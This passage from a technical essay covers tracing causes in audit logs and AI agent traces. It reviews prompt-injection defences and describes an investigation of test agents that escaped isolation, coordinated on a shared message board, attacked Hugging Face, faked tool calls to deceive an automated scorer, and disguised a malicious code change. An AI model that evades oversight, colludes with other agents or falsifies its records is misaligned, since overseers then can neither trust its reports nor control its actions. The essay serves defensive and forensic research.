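This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it leaves out the hardest part of a damage assessment. In the small web-server log, the backup program that read the attacker's file `tool` is in the forward trace from the attacker's connection but not in the backward trace from `login`, so it would count as contaminated. A tool would get the same score whether it wrongly blamed the program or correctly cleared it. Guerra and colleagues add that the labels can omit failed exploits and reconnaissance, because these lie outside the path of the successful attack.

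Different research groups also label the same recording very differently. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) compares two lists of attack nodes for a CADETS recording. The list from the developers of ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector, has 12,852 nodes, while the list from the developers of Orthrus, another detector, has 46. MAGIC, a third detector, has a precision of 0.944 when its alarms are scored against the longer list and less than 0.001 when the same alarms are scored against the shorter one.

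### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent re-evaluations have mostly tested intrusion detectors rather than tracing remedies, but they matter for tracing because researchers test both on many of the same recordings.

Moon and colleagues show how much a scoring rule can change the result. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on the CADETS recording, and only seven were on its own list of attack nodes, for a precision of 0.007. Its developers used a more generous rule that counts detections and ignores false alarms within two links of an attack node. This rule credits ThreaTrace with 12,847 detections and leaves 843 false alarms, for a precision of 0.938. It is particularly generous in a provenance graph, where two links through a busy process can reach much unrelated activity.

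Four of the nine released detectors that Moon and colleagues inspected also used the test labels to choose a model or threshold. To measure the effect, they took models already trained in four configurations and changed only the rule for choosing which saved version of each model to score. When the rule didn't use the test labels, the average scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the four configurations ranked in the same order.

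Guerra and colleagues tested four trained detectors on DARPA recordings without using the test period to choose models or thresholds. On CADETS, the detector Velox had a precision of 0.883 but an F1 of 0.007, so it found well under 1% of the attack processes. Its alarms could have alerted an analyst to the attack, but she would have had to find almost all of the attack processes herself.

They also tried a simple list that flags any process whose program name or path didn't appear in the training data. At the chosen thresholds, this list had the highest F1 on all four recordings, but lower thresholds changed this on at least two. On TRACE, Velox reached an F1 of 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the list. On THEIA, which had the most complete descriptions of processes and files, the researchers' own detector, Theseus, reached 0.62 against the list's 0.27. The lower thresholds were chosen using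 the test results, so these scores show what the detectors could achieve more than what a company should expect.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why simple methods do well. It examines the DARPA recordings and two related datasets, and finds that artificial background activity makes harmless behaviour easier for detectors to recognise, while conspicuous attacks are easier to catch. Ranking by rarity probably benefits too, because an attack stands out more against a repetitive background than it would on a computer in everyday use.

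The recordings also have gaps. In TRACE, 59% of the events don't link a known process to another process, a file or a connection, so Guerra and colleagues' graphs leave them out. FiveDirections has interruptions of up to 8.5 days and includes command lines for only 3.1% of its processes. A trace through such data may be small because links are missing rather than because a remedy works well. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) corrected errors in OpTC and produced new labels, but they note that its harmless activity is undocumented.

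### Evidence from analysts

Researchers usually report graph sizes and running times, which don't show whether an analyst would reach the right conclusion sooner. Moon and colleagues similarly argue that precision and alert counts don't establish how useful a detector is in practice, because that also depends on whether analysts make correct decisions and what those decisions cost.

Michael and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the vendor Carbon Black in which 75% of analysts called logs the most important resource for investigating threats. But this doesn't show that a provenance graph helps analysts more than a searchable list of events, or that a graph of 200 nodes helps them more than one of 2,000.

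A fairly small study could test this. Half the analysts could investigate attack 1 with the full trace and attack 2 with the reduced one, and the other half could do the reverse. Nobody would see the same attack twice, and comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the remedy from the difficulty of each attack. The researchers should also count how often analysts blamed a harmless program or declared an infected machine clean, since a remedy that saves an hour but causes more of these mistakes may not be worth using.

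## Whether traces of AI agents grow in the same way

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model. On each call, the model reads a text called the context and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out this action (a tool call), adds the outcome (a tool result) to the context and calls the model again. The record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results is the agent trace. If an agent deletes a database or sends out a private file, an investigator must find out which of the texts it had read led to that action. This is a backward trace, much like the one from the changed `login` program.

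The parts correspond fairly closely:

| Provenance graph | Agent trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Context | An audit log doesn't show a program's memory, but an agent trace usually includes the text of the context |
| Input, such as a file read | Tool result | The same text can serve as data and as an instruction |
| Output, such as a file write | Tool call | The model often writes down a reason before the call |
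| Child process | Sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of a task | A sub-agent may receive only a written assignment, not a copy of its parent's context |
| File that many processes read and write | Shared memory or message board | Each entry may have its own author and time |

### Counting the links

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, each after one new tool result, and keeps everything in a single context. The first action could depend on one result, the second on two, and the last on all 200. The number of possible result-to-action links is

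$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = \frac{200 \cdot 201}{2} = 20{,}100.$$

The average action has about 100 possible sources. If the run were twice as long, the total would rise to 80,200, so the total grows with the square of the running time, as it did for the browser.

The model's earlier outputs also stay in the context. If the model misreads the third result and writes down a wrong conclusion, action 150 may depend on that conclusion instead of on the result. Links from earlier actions to later ones add another 19,900 to the total.

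A context can hold only so much text, which limits the growth. If it holds only the latest 50 results and the program drops the older ones, the number of result-to-action links falls from 20,100 to 8,775. But if the program replaces the dropped text with a summary, the summary could contain something from any earlier result, so all 20,100 links are possible again.

A shared message board greatly increases the number of possible links. Ten separate agents with 200 actions each have 201,000 possible links in total. If they take turns, post every result to one board, and read the whole board before each action, the last action could depend on all 2,000 results, and the total rises to 2,001,000.

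### Weak links instead of false ones

In the browser example, nearly all the possible links were false because the browser handled each download separately. But a language model computes each output from its whole context, so every tool result can affect the next action at least slightly. Even with perfect taint tracking, the 200th action would get the labels of all 200 results, and all 20,100 links would remain.

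These links differ greatly in strength, however. One way to measure the strength of the link from result $r$ to action $a$ is to ask how much the probability of the action would change without that result. If $C$ is the context, then

$$s(r,a) = \left|\,P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \text{ without } r)\,\right|.$$

Suppose an agent deletes a folder, and the model had a 95% chance of choosing that action. The chance would have been 2% without a message asking it to free up disk space, and 94% without a weather report it had read earlier. Measured by the drop in probability, the message has a strength of 0.93 and the weather report 0.01. Few investigators would want the weather report in the graph, but to leave it out they need to set a minimum strength for the inputs they include.

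The size of the graph then depends on where they set that threshold. If each action depends strongly on one result, moderately on up to four others and weakly on the rest, a high threshold leaves 200 links, a medium one leaves 990, and no threshold leaves 20,100. In an ordinary program, data either flowed along a link or didn't, even if the log doesn't record which, but no equivalent fact determines how strong an influence has to be before it counts.

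A threshold can also hide a real cause. If two tool results contain the same instruction, removing either one may change nothing, because the other remains. Both would then get a strength near zero, although the agent wouldn't have acted without at least one of them. This could happen whenever an agent reads the same web page twice.

### What researchers record and measure

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) comes closest to counting the links in real agent traces. It grades each link by the evidence for it. A link is observed if the trace shows the access behind it, for example when a coding agent edits a file it had opened earlier. It is declared if added logging recorded a read or write that the ordinary trace omits, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is "full history", the conservative assumption applied to an agent, under which each step used every earlier step.

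Full history links each step to every earlier one, so a 200-step run has 19,900 links whatever the agent did. Zhao finds that links inferred this way carry no information beyond the run's length. Zhao observed far fewer links. Across six collections of agent runs, a chain that joins each step only to the one before it has 5.3 times as many links as Zhao observed. At that ratio, a 200-step run would have about 38 observed links. This estimate is rough because the runs differ in length and kind, and it leaves out any influence that doesn't involve a named file, record or other resource.

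Even an observed link doesn't prove that a step relied on what it accessed. The traces in one collection of database tasks don't show which read each write relied on, so Zhao links each important write to every earlier read.

Zhao also tested whether the links help predict which runs fail. Zhao altered the graphs so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. Predictions from the altered graphs were about as good as those from the originals in all six collections. This suggests that a graph can look informative mainly because of its size and density, but an investigator needs to know which steps mattered. The result doesn't show that the original links were wrong, because the prediction used only four summary figures for each graph, and the alteration couldn't change two of them.

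Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that reconstructs links from ordinary agent logs. It collects identifying strings, such as file names and web addresses, from each tool result. Let $K(e)$ be the strings that identify an item $e$, and $R(a)$ the references in the arguments of a later call $a$. AgentTrails adds a link if

$$K(e) \cap R(a) \neq \varnothing.$$

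It stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the program rejects any that would break the time order. A reader can tell exact matches from candidates and from the model's edits.

Exact matching avoids most of the 20,100 links but can miss important ones. If an agent reads a warning about a server and therefore uses a different server, the later call may not repeat any string from the warning. Finding such a link requires understanding the text, and Wu and colleagues say asking language models to infer dependencies from full traces "does not scale". AgentTrails therefore first looks for likely links and uses a model only for the ambiguous ones. The researchers labelled 234 correct links in ten traces by hand and call their preliminary results promising, but they don't report an error rate. They also say they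 haven't assessed how the system scales to very long traces or large collections.

*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule but adds a link only if the match is unique. The paper describes such a link as a record of reused text, not of causation. In tests on 2,000 questions about 1,207 agent runs, the system could retrieve only a limited part of the trace for each answer. Following links in the graph raised the share of questions with complete evidence by 4.55 percentage points. The gain was 11.83 points for questions that needed facts from several events, and close to zero for those about a single event.

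About two thirds of the questions needed only one passage from the trace. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests an investigator can answer many questions without reading most of the run. But a language model wrote the questions, which were mostly about facts rather than causes, and the runs came from artificial tasks. Wang and colleagues' retrieval study also had no list of correct dependencies to check its graphs against.

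No study seems to have measured dependency explosion in agent traces. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works, a third of them from 2026, and none of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final output. The review covers a curated selection, so it could have missed a benchmark that does. To measure dependency explosion, researchers would need to trace back from comparable actions in runs of different lengths, count the linked results at several thresholds, and check a sample of the links by experiment.

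### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence about very large agent traces comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers studied the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

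OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly file fragments, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 working years to read them all.

The board had the same effect as a file that everyone reads and writes. If the board counted as a single node, every agent that read it would depend on every agent that had posted before. With 1,200 agents arriving one after another, there would be 719,400 possible links between agents. The researchers avoided this by tracing each message separately, much as King and Chen suggested tracking blocks within a file instead of the whole file.

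A BackTracker-style trace could also have missed these links. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, so an agent could read the board by listing its folders. King and Chen left such listings out of their graphs, but here agents received instructions from each other mainly through listings. Including every listing would have added too many links. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the board's top level had already reached 14 MB, and an agent might have looked through it only for messages addressed to itself.

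The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They worked as follows:

1. The model searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or tampering with records, and rated its finds from 1 to 5.
2. In each stretch of transcript that fitted into one context, it picked out up to ten important messages that the agent had read and five that it had written.
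3. The researchers' software matched these reads and writes, which linked messages to their authors and readers.
4. The model scored each read from 1 to 5 according to how much the reader had changed what it did.

This amounts to a threshold on link strength. It made an unmanageable graph usable, but the limit of ten messages is arbitrary. The eleventh message in a busy stretch might have mattered more than anything the agent read in a quiet one. The scores also came from a model's judgement of the text, not from an experiment.

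The researchers estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Few companies could spend that much on one incident.

### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

Tracing messages to their authors worked well once the records were nearly complete. From a random sample of 100 messages, the analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. OpenAI had earlier assembled a set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It could trace only a quarter of roughly 300 messages about the attack to an author in that set, so a backward trace would usually have stopped at the board.

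The investigation also found that, in 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share of such agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. A trace based on time alone would have reached nearly every agent that read the board after the coordinator's first post.

In some cases, an agent's written reasoning showed whether it had copied another agent when timing couldn't. On 9 July, one agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox. About five hours later, another agent did the same, and a time-based trace would have linked the two. METR believes the second agent came up with the idea independently, because its reasoning described mailboxes as a new convention. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, which is good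 evidence of a real link. Instances of the same model may respond to the same problem in the same way, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of copying between them than between unrelated programs.

The order of events was less certain. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from clock times in tool results. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Most of these checks came from stretches with many known times. The estimates are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but tracing requires knowing that one agent posted a message before another read it, and an error of 12 seconds can reverse two events that were close together.

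Some activity was missing from the transcripts. Occasionally, an agent's working environment restarted, which erased part of the transcript and returned the agent's context to an earlier state. Its messages stayed on the board, and one agent later found messages it had written but had no record of sending in its context. Unlike restarting the browser, such a restart doesn't cut the links to earlier activity, because the information on the board survives it. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

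The researchers couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also couldn't fully check the analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages. In one case, an analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. In another, an agent reported differences that didn't exist between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers can't rule out that it misled them on purpose, although they found no specific case of this.

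A transcript also can't show why the model tended to act as it did, because that depends partly on training that took place before the trace began. Similarly, an attacker's file may predate the oldest log. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Stated reasons as evidence

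The reasoning in an agent trace is an advantage, since an audit log never includes a program's explanation for writing a file. But I don't think an investigator can treat that reasoning as proof of what caused an action. The model produces its reasoning from the same context as its actions, so the causes of the reasoning are also uncertain. The reasoning may omit something that influenced the action or mention something that had no effect.

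For example, the agent that started the board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. According to the record, others found the board and began posting after that agent's first message, so it had apparently failed to recognise its own part in what happened.

Stated reasons also don't always narrow the search. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and found an average of 3.7 per agent. Nearly all expressed interest in how the software scored their test, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The labels don't show which motives an agent needed in order to join, and the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully.

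Agents can also deliberately falsify their traces. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to notice. The agents faked the calls to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few systems that were reported to protect traces against tampering, so this weakness probably isn't limited to OpenAI.

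The reasoning text seems to have been more trustworthy than the record of actions in this respect. The researchers looked for evidence that agents planned to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. However, reasoning can be sincere and still be wrong about its causes. It can also mislead a reader who takes it at face value, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it summarised the transcripts. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

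Running an agent again without a particular message would have directly tested whether that message led it to join the attack. The researchers couldn't do this for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind them after the incident. Their conclusions about why agents acted therefore rest on what the agents wrote and the order of events.

Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a sound argument in the transcript may have had no influence. An investigator can put more weight on a stated reason if it names a specific message, the agent had read that message shortly before, and the agent's behaviour then changed. The agent that copied the mailbox convention meets all three conditions. A general remark about helping other agents doesn't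 identify a source, so the investigator still has nearly as many possible links to consider.

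## Which remedies work for AI agents

Most remedies for ordinary provenance graphs work by identifying inputs that an output didn't use. In the 200-step run, hardly any of the 20,100 possible links are strictly false, so a remedy has to involve either changing what the model reads or judging which influences are too weak to matter. A developer has to build in changes to what the model reads beforehand, while an investigator can judge the influences afterwards.

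### Separate contexts

Suppose a developer divides the 200 steps among ten sub-agents, each with 20 steps and its own context. Each sub-agent then has $20 \cdot 21 / 2 = 210$ possible links from results to actions, or 2,100 in total. But sub-agents usually need to share information to be useful. If each one ends by writing a summary that the next one reads, the tenth sub-agent's first action could depend on any of the 180 earlier results.

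| Design | Possible result-to-action links |
|---|---|
| One context for all 200 steps | 20,100 |
| Ten sub-agents that pass nothing on | 2,100 |
| Ten sub-agents, each of which reads the previous one's summary | 20,100 |
| Ten sub-agents side by side, and a coordinator that reads all ten summaries before one final action | 2,300 |

The third design is easier to investigate than its total suggests, because all 18,000 links between different sub-agents pass through nine summaries. An investigator can read those summaries and follow up the one that matters. But a source may have influenced a sub-agent even if the summary doesn't mention it. For example, if a sub-agent ruled out a supplier because of a web page, its summary might list only the remaining suppliers and leave out the page.

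Splitting a single context by turn, as BEEP splits a program by loop pass, would delete links without any evidence that they are false. An agent's context carries everything from one turn to the next, so result 3 is still in the model's input when it chooses action 150. Each turn has one new result and one action, so the split would keep only 200 links and delete 19,900. BEEP can split by loop pass because it separately records the few memory links that carry work between passes.

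A clean boundary requires the next model call to start with a new context and the trace to record everything that crosses over. This includes the written assignment, the summary, shared files, stored memories and the state of any tools, such as the pages open in a browser. A new context does little to separate the new sub-agent from the old one if the new one immediately reads the old one's notes.

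Agents have one advantage over ordinary programs here, because a language model normally carries nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding program puts into the context. An agent's developer can log the exact inputs to every call, whereas Lee and colleagues had to discover unit boundaries in training runs.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before an agent acts. It is mainly meant to stop attacks, but the labels can also help an investigator see where a value came from. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every input. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

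Developers worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent will read. A typical rule therefore lets an agent make a payment or send a message only if it based that decision on trusted data alone.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), passing labels through a language model remains an open problem, and for now the output has to get the labels of all the inputs. If the third result in the 200-step run is an untrusted web page, every action from the third onwards (198 of the 200) counts as untrusted, and the rule blocks any payment or message among them. Researchers call this label creep, and DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a Columbia University project page, calls it "taint explosion". The same conservative assumption causes dependency explosion in provenance graphs, but here it stops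 the agent from working.

One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this with two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks them before each tool call.

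Suppose a user asks the agent to send the total of her latest invoice to her accountant. The program finds the invoice, has the second model extract the total, and sends it. Malicious text in the invoice could change the total, but it can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads the invoice. The trace is also short, since the choice of steps depends only on the request and the total depends only on the invoice. If every action in the 200-step run used one result, 200 links would remain.

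*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents. In its example, injected content reaches two agents through their tools, and CaMeL stops it from influencing what either agent does next. If the ten sub-agents treated each other's summaries the same way, no summary could change the next sub-agent's plan.

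### FIDES and the cost of isolation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a separate model to process the contents, or read them itself, in which case the context gets the stricter label.

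Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, using GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent and with a stricter version that can never look inside a variable. Task completion is the average across the four environments without attacks. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Rules enforced? | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
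|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0 | 41.9% |
| Variables only | No | 0 | 46.5% |
| Variables only | Yes | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50.0% |

Enforcing the rules stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. FIDES lost fewer tasks to enforcement, but still completed far fewer than an unprotected agent. The loss was smaller with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both followed the rules, and only 6.3 points fewer when neither did.

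The drop in task completion also depends on the type of task. On chat tasks, enforcing the rules cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0%. On travel tasks, the ordinary agent did better than FIDES under the rules (73% against 41%), because the rules let many travel tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

These results measure how well labels prevent attacks, not how well they help an investigator trace one. I expect the variables to help with tracing too, because their names show where the data came from. A call that contains `#read_emails_0.subject` refers to the subject line of a particular email, the sort of exact reference that Wu and colleagues' AgentTrails looks for. An "untrusted" label alone would be much less useful to an investigator, because it doesn't identify which of 200 results the data came from.

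FIDES also has a gap similar to the problem of decisions in taint tracking. It tracks data the agent passes on, but not information the agent reveals through its choice of actions. For example, if a confidential file determines which of two websites the agent visits, the sites' owners could learn something about the file. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many tool calls.

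*SPA* (2026) does include decisions. It gives each step $s$ the label

$$\lambda(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the values the step uses, $pc$ is the label of the decisions that led to it, and $\sqcup$ means taking the stricter label. If an untrusted email determines whether the agent runs a 20-step branch, all 20 steps count as untrusted, even those that use nothing from the email. SPA also keeps labels on stored data between requests, which closes another route around a clean boundary.

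Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise but did not test it. The separate model may return only a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and the rules may then let the agent act on the answer. A yes or no is too short to contain a malicious instruction, but it can still determine whether the agent makes a payment, so an investigator should treat it as a strong link.

All of these results call for some caution, partly because the systems are new. Wang and colleagues note that the unreviewed papers in their survey are concentrated in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and observability, and they list the FIDES paper as unreviewed.

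### Keeping only the influential labels

Isolation requires knowing in advance which data the model may read. Another approach lets the model read everything and then checks what it needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The model produces an output $y$ from the full context $C$.
2. The system removes every document with a stricter label, such as "untrusted", which leaves a smaller context $C'$.
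3. It compares how well the model predicts $y$ from each context. If $U$ is the prediction score, the system accepts the smaller context when $U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C') \le \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen tolerance.
4. The model answers again using only $C'$, and the system returns this new answer with the less strict label.

In the last step, the model writes the final answer without reading the removed documents, so their content can't affect the answer directly. A threshold that only drops weak links from the graph wouldn't ensure this. Suppose each action in the 200-step run needs at most five results and the system reruns the model with only those. Then 990 links remain as possible dependencies, and the other 19,110 are false because the model didn't read those results in the rerun. The removed documents can still have a little influence, since the first answer helped determine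 which documents the system kept.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 models. In one test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, which gives 16,384 possible combinations. The method identified exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. In another test, 20 of 40 short agent conversations contained an untrusted document that the answer didn't need. The method relaxed the label in 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

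The method did less well on news articles, where it relaxed the label in 57% of possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. An attacker can also make it less useful by adding distracting text that stops it from finding a smaller context that works. With only two labels, the method needs few extra model calls. If each of the 200 results had its own label, there would be an enormous number of combinations, although the search skips many of them.

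*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) avoids repeated calls by reading the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text contributes at each point in the computation. It learns from labelled examples which attention patterns mean that the output used an input, and takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

In model calls from open-source programs, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output's content, decisions or format. When set to miss about 1% of the real links, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, which come from unused inputs. It would therefore remove only about 5% to 9% of all the links in such programs. An agent's context probably contains more unused text, because it can accumulate 200 tool results that nobody selected as carefully as the inputs to a single prompt. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of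 the labels that came from unused inputs.

*GIF* (2026) instead measures how much the output would shift if the model's internal representation of an input changed slightly. Xu and colleagues object that this signal vanishes when the model is confident. If a message clearly says "delete the folder", a slight change to it may make no difference, even though the agent would not have deleted the folder without it. Confident outputs are common; for one model they tested, one output in five left less than 1% of the probability to any alternative.

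### Rerunning the model without an input

An investigator who has the recorded context can also measure a link's strength directly by removing one text and rerunning the model to see how the output changes. RAIN, by contrast, replays a program exactly as it ran.

The last action in the 200-step run could depend on 200 results and 199 earlier outputs, so she needs 399 reruns to test every text. She has to include the outputs because removing a result may change nothing if the model has already written down a conclusion from it. The test then identifies that conclusion, and she repeats the test to find what the conclusion was based on. Following a trail through ten actions would take up to about 4,000 reruns. Testing every possible link from a result to an action would take 20,100 reruns, even without testing the outputs.

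Models usually choose among possible outputs at random, so the same context can lead to different actions and the test may take more runs. If the investigator can read the probabilities from the model, one rerun per text is enough. Otherwise she has to run each version repeatedly and count how often the action occurs. This sampling is practical only for strong links. A drop from 95% to 2% shows up within a few runs, but she would need about 8,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 94%.

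Rerunning the rest of the task isn't a good substitute. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can call different tools in a different order each time it attempts the same task. The tools could also return new results or send real messages.

Removing one text at a time also misses inputs that can replace each other, such as two messages that both tell the agent to delete a folder. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by adding the texts to an empty context in many orders and averaging the effect of each addition. Each message gets all the credit in the half of the orders where it is added before the other, and none in the rest, so it scores 0.5 instead of zero.

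Averaging over many orders is slow in a long context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by scoring groups of texts. To find the five most important of 200 passages, TracLLM starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half, and repeats until each group contains one passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, although each score can require several model calls.

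In one test, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words and used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, ran on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |
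| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Give the model each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |

Removing one passage at a time failed because four copies of the instruction always remained. Each copy was enough to cause the wrong answer, so testing each passage alone worked as well as TracLLM and took about 1% of the time. But in another test, with GPT-4o-mini, two texts caused the wrong answer only in combination. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM. I would still test each passage alone first, because this can identify a single decisive instruction within seconds.

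TracLLM also did well on an agent that retrieved past cases from its memory. The context held 50 stored cases, three of them malicious, and TracLLM's top five included 98–100% of the malicious ones. Removing those five cut the attacks' success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%. This is strong evidence because the test measured both whether TracLLM picked the right cases and what effect removing them had.

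Asking a model which texts it used is much less reliable. When GPT-4o had to cite its sources for answers based on planted false information, it found 88% of the planted texts in one dataset. It found only 50% when each planted text included the instruction "Do not cite this passage".

Investigating a real agent would probably be harder than these tests. Wang and colleagues made the model always choose its most likely output, which removes random variation. Most of the planted texts were also designed to change the answer on their own, whereas an agent's honest mistake may depend on several weak influences. At 404 seconds per output, tracing all 200 actions would take more than 22 hours. Newer methods that use attention, such as *AttnTrace* (2025) and Sightline, should be better suited to a first pass. Sightline also handled duplicated text almost perfectly, while removing one input at a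 time did little better than guessing in some of Xu and colleagues' tests.

### What is safe to drop from an agent trace

There appears to be no published test of which events an investigator can safely remove from an agent trace, so the rules for audit logs are the best starting point. Several of them don't carry over:

| Rule for audit logs | Does it work for an agent trace? |
|---|---|
| Drop repeated events that carry nothing new | Not safely, because a repeated instruction may persuade a model that ignored it once |
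| Drop dead ends, as LogGC does | Only if the text never entered any context, because a model can use a result without mentioning it |
| Drop failed calls | No, because the agent reads the error message and may act on it |
| Merge files with similar names | Only for display, because two similar web pages may contain different instructions |

One way to shrink a trace without losing information is to store each tool result once, with an ordered list of the results in each context. After 200 steps, this requires 200 copies of tool results, while storing the full context before every call requires 20,100. The trace also has to keep any summary that replaced older text, because the model received the summary and not the original.

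AgentTrails offers a different kind of reduction for developers who compare many runs of the same task. It merges similar steps across runs and lets the user hide steps that few runs share. This helps developers learn how a task normally goes. In an investigation, however, a step that occurs in only one run may be the attack, and Wu and colleagues say that rare branches can reveal anomalies. An investigator should start with those branches instead of hiding them.

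Ranking rules need similar care. MORSE reduces suspicion over time because an exploit normally succeeds or fails within a fraction of a second. An instruction in an agent's context doesn't expire, and the agent may follow it 100 steps later, when an opportunity arises. MORSE also treats data as safer after several harmless programs have handled it. But a sub-agent that summarises a malicious web page may repeat the page's instruction in its own words, which could make the next agent more likely to follow it.

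Scores based on data size don't transfer well to AI agents either, since one sentence in a long report can determine an action. I think measured influence is the best basis for ranking. The investigator could follow exact references first, then use attention to shortlist other texts, and save reruns for the few links that would change her conclusion. To check a ranking, researchers could plant known causes in long runs and count how often the ranking keeps them, much as Michael and colleagues measured the evidence left in reduced audit logs.

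### Can useful agents stay traceable?

Developers may be able to make agents traceable because they control what a model reads. They can give each task a new context, keep untrusted data in named variables and log every input, without reverse-engineering anyone's software. They have reason to do this to defend against prompt injection, even if they never expect to investigate an incident.

Many tasks also don't require mixed inputs. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to read the data before it can choose its tool calls. By their percentages, about 77 of the 97 tasks don't require this. For example, an agent can summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague without the planning model reading the emails. The drawbacks of isolation should also shrink as models get better at planning, as they did between GPT-4o and o1.

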